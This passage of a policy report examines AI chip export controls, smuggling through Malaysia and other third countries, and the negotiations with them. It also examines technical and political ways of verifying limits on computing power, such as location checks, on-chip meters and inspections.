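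*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used shipment records to identify 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth about $13.4 million. That total is less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found in Malaysia's trade alone, though Kondi warned that it understates the true volume.

Host governments have information that American officials lack, including how much electricity their data centres can use. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. A Thai regulator who knew about the order could have asked where the company planned to run the servers.

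### Who is responsible for a smuggled chip

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing the chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

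The hearing did not establish how many chips had been diverted. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) calls this the most important question and says Huang's answers about Megaspeed were evasive. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said Nvidia can't be accountable for whom its customers sell to.

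The American government bears some of the responsibility. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why it had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire points out that American rules did not restrict AI chip sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, and one such firm had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. Stricter customs checks in Malaysia would not have closed that gap.

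This history makes it easier for third countries to argue that Washington is asking them to fix a problem that began elsewhere. Nvidia knows whom it sold to, American investigators can demand its records, and Malaysian officers can open a crate in a Malaysian warehouse. Stopping a shipment may require all three, but the United States can order only Nvidia and its own investigators to act.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

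A Chinese developer can use American chips that never enter China. It can, for example, send its data to a rented cluster in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. This was generally legal until November 2026, because American export rules covered moving or transferring the chips but not selling time on them. The chips' owner could rent them to anyone except blacklisted firms, and for all but some forbidden uses, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, among others.

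The November rule closes much of this gap by putting a condition on the chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated as:

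total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold. The 760-H100 threshold would keep Chinese developers from renting enough compute in one place for a frontier run today. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, two years from now a run of that size would match one that takes almost 9 × 10²⁵ operations today.

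Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones that choose what online shoppers see.

Much of the checking falls to data-centre operators, who have to find out who owns and controls their customers. Washington can punish a careless operator by refusing it more chips. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but a weaker one to a company that already has the chips it needs. The host government can do more because it can demand company records and enter the building. Malaysia has told its data-centre operators not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed and six affiliates that Washington has blacklisted. It has also asked the United States to explain how the rule applies to services to third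 parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is not entirely secure. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable. Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to follow up with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips.

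### The AI Diffusion Rule

Washington's most ambitious attempt to set terms for third countries was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan | no national cap |
| Middle | most other countries, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | national cap |
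| Bottom | China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes | almost none |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not count towards the middle tier's three-year cap of about 50,000. A middle-tier company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Top-tier companies could build data centres in middle-tier countries under a general authorisation if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it.

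Unlike Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the rule capped how many chips even a compliant country could buy. The cap was high enough for frontier research at the time, since a country with 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But it was much too low for a country that wanted to become a data-centre hub. Megaspeed alone imported more than twice as many chips as the cap would have allowed all of Malaysia.

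Both friends of the United States and countries it distrusted objected to the rule, as did Nvidia. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, although all 27 share a single market. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on some member states and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest.

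The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025, the day Trump began a tour of the Gulf states, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. One reason the bureau gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

It is hard to say how much the excluded countries contributed to the rule's withdrawal. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry as well as from partners and allies, and a new administration had little reason to defend a rule that its predecessor issued in its last week. But the bureau cited those countries' resentment as a reason to withdraw the rule, which suggests that the government thought their consent mattered. The episode doesn't show whether they would have obeyed the caps, because they never had to.

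The US government then negotiated with individual governments for 18 months before issuing the November 2026 rule, which formally rescinded the old one, including its national caps. The new rule restores licence requirements for the countries that had them before 2025, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, and extends them to Malaysia, Brazil and three others. Poland, Switzerland and India are better off than they would have been under the caps. Malaysian companies may be worse off, because the old rule would have given their country a published quota, and they now have to apply for licences without knowing how many chips American officials will approve. The exemption for American companies also gives them an advantage over Malaysian competitors.

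### Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and India

All three countries were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, but they have since received quite different terms.

The United Arab Emirates initially sided with the United States over China. In December 2023, Peng Xiao, the head of the country's leading AI company, G42, told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides". G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so this was close to a government position. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and began replacing its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

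In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with America's, including protections against diversion. Press reports described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would receive 100,000. Deliveries were slower than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even so, 35,000 of those chips provide more computing power than the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country before 2028.

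India has given up less. In a joint statement in February 2025, while the caps were still due to take effect, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Trump promised a plan to build large-scale American-origin AI infrastructure in India. A year later, their governments said they would significantly increase trade in graphics processors and other data-centre goods. India has also bought tens of thousands of mostly foreign processors for a public computing programme, and its technology minister has talked of designing an Indian processor within a few years. India is buying American chips while trying to improve its fallback, as Clayton and colleagues would expect.

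The November rule imposes no general licence requirement on India, even though Kondi's smuggling routes include it. The volume smuggled through India may be small. India is also a huge market that Washington wants as a partner against China, and it can probably resist pressure that Malaysia cannot.

Malaysia had less bargaining power and stood to lose more in a short time. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), and its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit. The day after Johari told operators to comply with the new rule, a deputy minister said customs and enforcement agencies would help review past shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

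Malaysia has also set a limit by accepting American conditions only for American firms. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he had put this position to Trump in Manila, according to The Straits Times. He added that if China put similar conditions on its own companies, that would be up to the companies. This principle would let Washington control a great deal, since Nvidia is American, but would not let it require Malaysia to shut out Huawei.

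By 6 December, Anwar was calling the matter "quite worrying" but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

| | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for AI chips, December 2026 | new requirement, American companies exempt | required, as before 2025 | no general requirement |
| Main offer to Washington | permits for re-exports, action against blacklisted firms | separation from Chinese suppliers, investment, security rules | a large market and strategic partnership |
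| What it refuses or keeps open | exclusion of Chinese investors | little in public | its own chip designs |

### Chinese AI chips abroad

Events in Malaysia briefly seemed to support CSIS's warning that caps would help China win over third countries. In May 2025, a week after Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed. The planned deployment was also small compared with Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips, which were 45 times as large.

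American pressure probably contributed to the retreat. The bureau had warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, because Huawei may have made them with American technology. A Malaysian data centre that bought them might have lost its supply of Nvidia chips.

Huawei also had little to sell. According to press reports in July 2025, it was offering a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a deal. It has since put off its global launch. So far, the feared shift to Chinese suppliers has consisted mostly of announcements.

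However, Chinese exports could matter even if they were much smaller than Nvidia's. If Huawei exported a twentieth of its 2026 output, it would ship the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, almost as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed one middle-tier country over three years. That could be enough for a small country to withstand an American refusal to sell it chips. Beijing might accept having fewer chips at home if it wanted to win an ally or weaken the American controls. Until it does, threatening to buy Chinese chips gives a third country little leverage.

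It has also become harder to design a chip at home and have TSMC make it. The November rule gives chip designers in the countries that need licences fewer ways to show a factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip. The bureau wants to catch Chinese companies that operate through other countries, but genuine Malaysian and Brazilian designers face the same obstacle.

### Why they have bargained and stayed

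This record offers a lot of support for the view that suppliers can enforce rules without third countries' consent. No third country has responded to American controls by moving its AI industry to Chinese chips. The UAE gave up Chinese technology to get Nvidia's, and Malaysia moved to comply with a rule while still asking Washington to explain it.

The same record suggests that consent matters. The United States withdrew the caps that applied to most of the world before they took effect, and the UAE obtained chips on better terms than the caps offered. The United States also still needs customs officers in transit countries to open crates. A government that only wants to avoid punishment can warn its data centres and investigate slowly, and the United States would struggle to prove that the government wasn't trying.

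The two readings conflict less if one separates rules on China's access to chips from rules on third countries' own access. Third countries have mostly gone along with demands not to help China get chips, such as re-export permits and action against blacklisted firms. These demands cost them some business but don't restrict their own AI plans. They objected much more to limits on how many chips they could have themselves. Safety rules that capped training runs or computing clusters everywhere would be closer to the limits they resisted. Malaysia's help against smugglers is therefore weak evidence that it would accept such rules from the same suppliers.

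All of this happened while Chinese chips were scarce abroad. Third countries could become less dependent on American suppliers once Huawei can fill export orders, but that is unlikely to happen on a large scale for several years, based on Epoch AI's forecasts.

In April 2026, Chatham House argued for controls that states share, with several layers, including compute thresholds, limits on how people can query powerful models, and checks on who reaches them through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all of these than a chip ban. But if each country runs its own version, people will exploit the gaps between jurisdictions. Malaysia's search for importers' names shows one such gap, which an agreement to share sales records could close with little effort. Requiring chips to report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would, might also help, but the location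 reports would not show Malaysia who is renting the chips.

Chatham House thinks Washington's frequent policy changes give middle powers good reason to spread their AI infrastructure among like-minded states. Since January 2025, Malaysia has faced a cap, then no cap, and then a licence requirement. A government with that experience may cooperate this year and still spend money to reduce its dependence on American chips. Spreading infrastructure across more countries would also mean that more governments have to agree before shared controls can work.

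## Checking how countries use their own computing power

Export licences and customs permits control chips that are changing hands. Once a chip is in a data centre, it can run for years, and refusing to sell its owner another one doesn't reveal whether the first is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that the owner's government promised not to train. Refusing sales reveals even less about chips that a country makes itself. An agreement that limits training runs, like the Pause Button, therefore also needs verification.

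Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into finding the chips that already exist, following new ones from the factory into monitored data centres, and checking what the monitored chips do. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because better algorithms make it possible to break the rules with smaller, less conspicuous data centres. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside objections based on sovereignty. However, their method of checking monitored chips starts with giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which only the host government can grant.

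The methods differ in whose help they need:

| Who has to help | Methods | What they can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody in the country concerned | satellite images, spying, public documents | where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use | in use |
| the chip's manufacturer | sales records, location checks, meters built into chips | who bought a chip, where it is, how much work it has done | a chip registry and location checks need some engineering; meters need years of research |
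| the host state | electricity records, inspections, cameras, records of what the chips ran | which chips are in a building and what they are doing | inspections are possible now; proof of what a chip computed needs research |

The readiness ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Outsiders can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, but getting meter readings requires the local utility's cooperation.

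### What outsiders can see

Suppose a country wants to secretly complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, the country needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 45 megawatts.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because sites that large need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove their heat. A 10-megawatt AI site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

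If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same result takes a thirty-sixth as much computing after two years. The country then needs about 900 chips and just over 1 megawatt. It can cool them with the kind of air-cooled chillers that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote a program to recognise data centres. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all the smaller ones. The sample included only four smaller sites, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

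At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site holds about 7,100 chips and can perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year, a 90-day run started about ten months from now could achieve a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today. With fourfold yearly gains, the wait would be 13 months. A government could also complete all 10²⁶ operations without better algorithms by running the same chips for a little over 13 months.

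A government could also divide the work among several small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so they base their upper limit mainly on ownership records. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves around a million unaccounted for.

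Finding a data centre doesn't establish what it is for or how powerful it is. Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus was about four times its low estimate, even though nobody was hiding the campus.

Electricity records could narrow the search because AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. No published study has measured how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm. When real cases are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. If a country has one hidden AI site and 2,000 ordinary buildings with a similar load, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary buildings produces 100 false alarms. Inspectors could visit every flagged building if the government let them in. Without that permission, the list is weak evidence that the country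 has broken its promise.

### What the manufacturer can add

Sales records show how many chips a country should have. In a draft treaty, Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that national authorities see the complete records, while international inspectors check samples of them. Sampling can work well. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a list is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, their chance of discovering a gap is approximately

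1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the list has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But the inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and arrive before the owner can move replacements into place.

Location checks could replace some of these visits. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

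maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives over fibre 4 milliseconds after a query comes from within 400 kilometres. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without getting another device to answer in its place.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) considers this the most promising way to locate chips and estimates that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the software built into them.

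Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but it may not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia. Location checks also don't show who is renting the chip or for what. They are therefore much better suited to detecting smuggling than to verifying a treaty on training runs.

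The secret key is a weak point because someone with physical access to the chip might extract it and put it in a device in Malaysia, which could then answer location checks in place of a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

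On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming where its products are. It has not set a start date. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a tiny fraction of the world's total. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations support the signed reports the tool relies on.

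Buyers have a strong incentive to accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

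To check a limit on training, a chip would have to count its own operations. In one design, the manufacturer scatters 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it receives a new signed licence. The circuits would take up little space, since they need up to 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in total, which is half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But nobody has built a working version, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become common. If work began now, the chips would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034.

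A government with good laboratories could probably defeat the meter on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Designers therefore aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. Because someone must be able to examine the chips for signs of tampering, even chips that monitor their own use require inspections.

### Chips that the suppliers do not make

Nvidia can build meters into its chips, and the US government can order it to, but neither has that power over Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese government could tell Huawei to install meters, but other governments would then be relying on hardware designed under the authority of the state they wanted to check.

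Domestic production also makes a country's chips harder for outsiders to count. Epoch AI could estimate how many chips Huawei makes partly because so much of the memory came from foreign suppliers, whose sales were roughly known. As the Chinese company CXMT replaces Samsung and SK Hynix, foreign sales records will become less useful for estimating Huawei's output. Useful Chinese immersion DUV machines will probably arrive in the early 2030s, at about the same time as widespread on-chip meters. Suppliers might therefore finish developing the meters just as China, the country that most concerns them, stops needing the chips that contain them.

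Existing chips are less of a problem if the concern is relative power. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will account for only about 2% of it in four years. But if the existing 20 million chips were each as fast as an H100, they could do about 600 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. If such a run could produce a model that the rules forbid, old chips without meters would remain dangerous for as long as they worked.

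### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Like the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, it may become law as part of the annual defence bill. Congress had not released the final text of that bill by 4 December.

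The committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether an exported chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose location checks, audits at the buyer's site or another method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, so a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming could move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because occasional audits are reliable only if the buyer can't predict them.

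In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

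The bill does not require a way to switch chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The clause addresses one objection from chip buyers, but only if they trust Congress not to change the law later.

### China's summons of Nvidia

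On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain possible backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. According to TRT World, it also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

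Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News). The following week it argued publicly against building kill switches into chips, because hackers could find and use them. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

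The regulator conflated what American lawmakers wanted, what engineers could build, and what the H20 already contained. The H100, a close relative of the H20, can prove its identity with a key fixed at the factory, which is the starting point for a location check, so the concern about tracking was technically reasonable. But a manufacturer can't necessarily shut down a chip just because the chip can sign a message, and a design for a kill switch doesn't show that Nvidia had installed one.

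Beijing may have had commercial reasons too. A security warning gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei just as Nvidia was returning, and Beijing has since discouraged purchases of the better H200. The summons alone doesn't show how much of the motive was fear and how much was industrial policy. Fear of hidden devices was understandable, though. CryptoRank, a weak source repeating another outlet's story, described American investigators secretly placing location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers.

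The regulator publicly justified the summons as protecting Chinese users' networks and data, and did not complain that the export controls were unfair. The dispute concerned foreign chips rather than foreign inspectors, so it is only indirect evidence of how China would respond to a request to open its data centres. But it suggests Beijing would object to any check that gave Washington information or control, even if both countries had agreed on the limits for AI.

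### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Resentment of imposed rules may well be part of why states refuse inspection, and this is a common argument against imposing them. But states also have other reasons to refuse, which could remain even under an agreement that everyone considered fair.

The most obvious reason for a government to resist inspection is military secrecy. The same data centre can serve a chatbot, break codes and simulate weapons, so a government might accept a limit on training runs and still not want foreigners to learn which buildings its armed forces use. Spying is a related worry, because an inspector who can see what a chip is computing may also learn how a model works, and a thief can copy a model's weights. The United States has no reason to resent rules that it wrote, but it shares these worries. It would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the data centres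 where American companies train their best models.

If countries refuse inspectors mainly out of resentment, giving them a fair say in the rules should make them willing to accept inspection. If they refuse mainly to protect secrets, limiting what inspectors can learn should matter more. The START treaty of 1991 offers some support for the second explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but under the treaty they let each other's inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories. This shows that hostility alone need not prevent inspection, but it does not fully separate the effects of fairness and secrecy, because both sides had agreed to the rules and both had to admit inspectors.

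China has also admitted American inspectors under pressure. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would move foreign companies towards its blacklist if their governments kept preventing checks on how they used American goods. By the end of that year, Beijing had cooperated with enough checks for the bureau to take about two dozen Chinese companies off a warning list, even though Washington had just imposed broad chip controls on China. But these checks covered particular companies and imported goods, so they were much less intrusive than continuous monitoring of China's largest AI data centres would be.

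India reportedly refused to accept American safeguards on a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s. This case is harder to classify because the refusal could reflect wounded pride, military secrecy or a reasonable fear that the conditions would become stricter, and the available accounts don't make clear which of these motives were behind it.

In third countries, refusal to allow inspections may be a smaller problem than half-hearted cooperation. A commercial data centre in Malaysia probably has fewer military secrets than one in China, and its owner wants more Nvidia chips. Malaysia's government has asked Washington for more information about who imports the chips. A resentful government in that position could admit inspectors and then take weeks to find the records they asked for.

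Suppliers can make inspection a condition of selling chips, and a buyer that needs the chips has a reason to agree. That condition gives suppliers much less influence over China while Beijing is turning down chips that Washington has approved. The operator of a Chinese data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips would have even less to lose by refusing inspection.

### Checks designed for rivals

Engineers have tried to reduce what inspectors need to learn. The simplest approach is for two rival states to jointly monitor a data centre's gates and fences to make sure that nobody adds or removes chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years, since large data centres already have fences and cameras. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements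 on AI*, add a practice from nuclear inspections, in which a state hands over a facility's design so that inspectors can compare it with the building.

Software can often recognise AI training from its patterns of power use and network traffic, whereas cameras at the gate cannot show what the chips are computing. In cooperative tests, the software identified training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

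A stronger check is to repeat parts of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each one, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer has lied about 5% of the intervals, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, by the same formula as before. For a run with 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 60 takes 0.6% of the original computation.

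If one side repeated the other's calculations to check them, each would worry that the other's computers could steal the data or fake the result. One proposal is to use a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but the method is not yet provably secure. Chips can also give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.

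*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust a security circuit inside each chip. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a much longer piece of data. If the host later shows inspectors altered data, its fingerprint won't match the recorded one. The fingerprint does not by itself reveal the original data. Because the design works at the level of the whole cluster, it might suit Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's.

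One proposal for off-switches would require approval from most or all of a defined group of governments, so that the United States could not on its own disable another country's chips. This might make off-switches more acceptable to third countries, but it would do little for a state that expected the other governments to side with the United States. A state with a veto could also block enforcement against itself.

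None of these designs solves the problem of undeclared 1-megawatt sites. The fingerprinting design explicitly excludes undeclared chips, and cameras cover only known data centres. Treaty designers therefore often add challenge inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can also carry out. Inspectors could demand to see any suspicious building at short notice, including one on a military base. This is the access governments are most likely to refuse, even under rules they helped to write.
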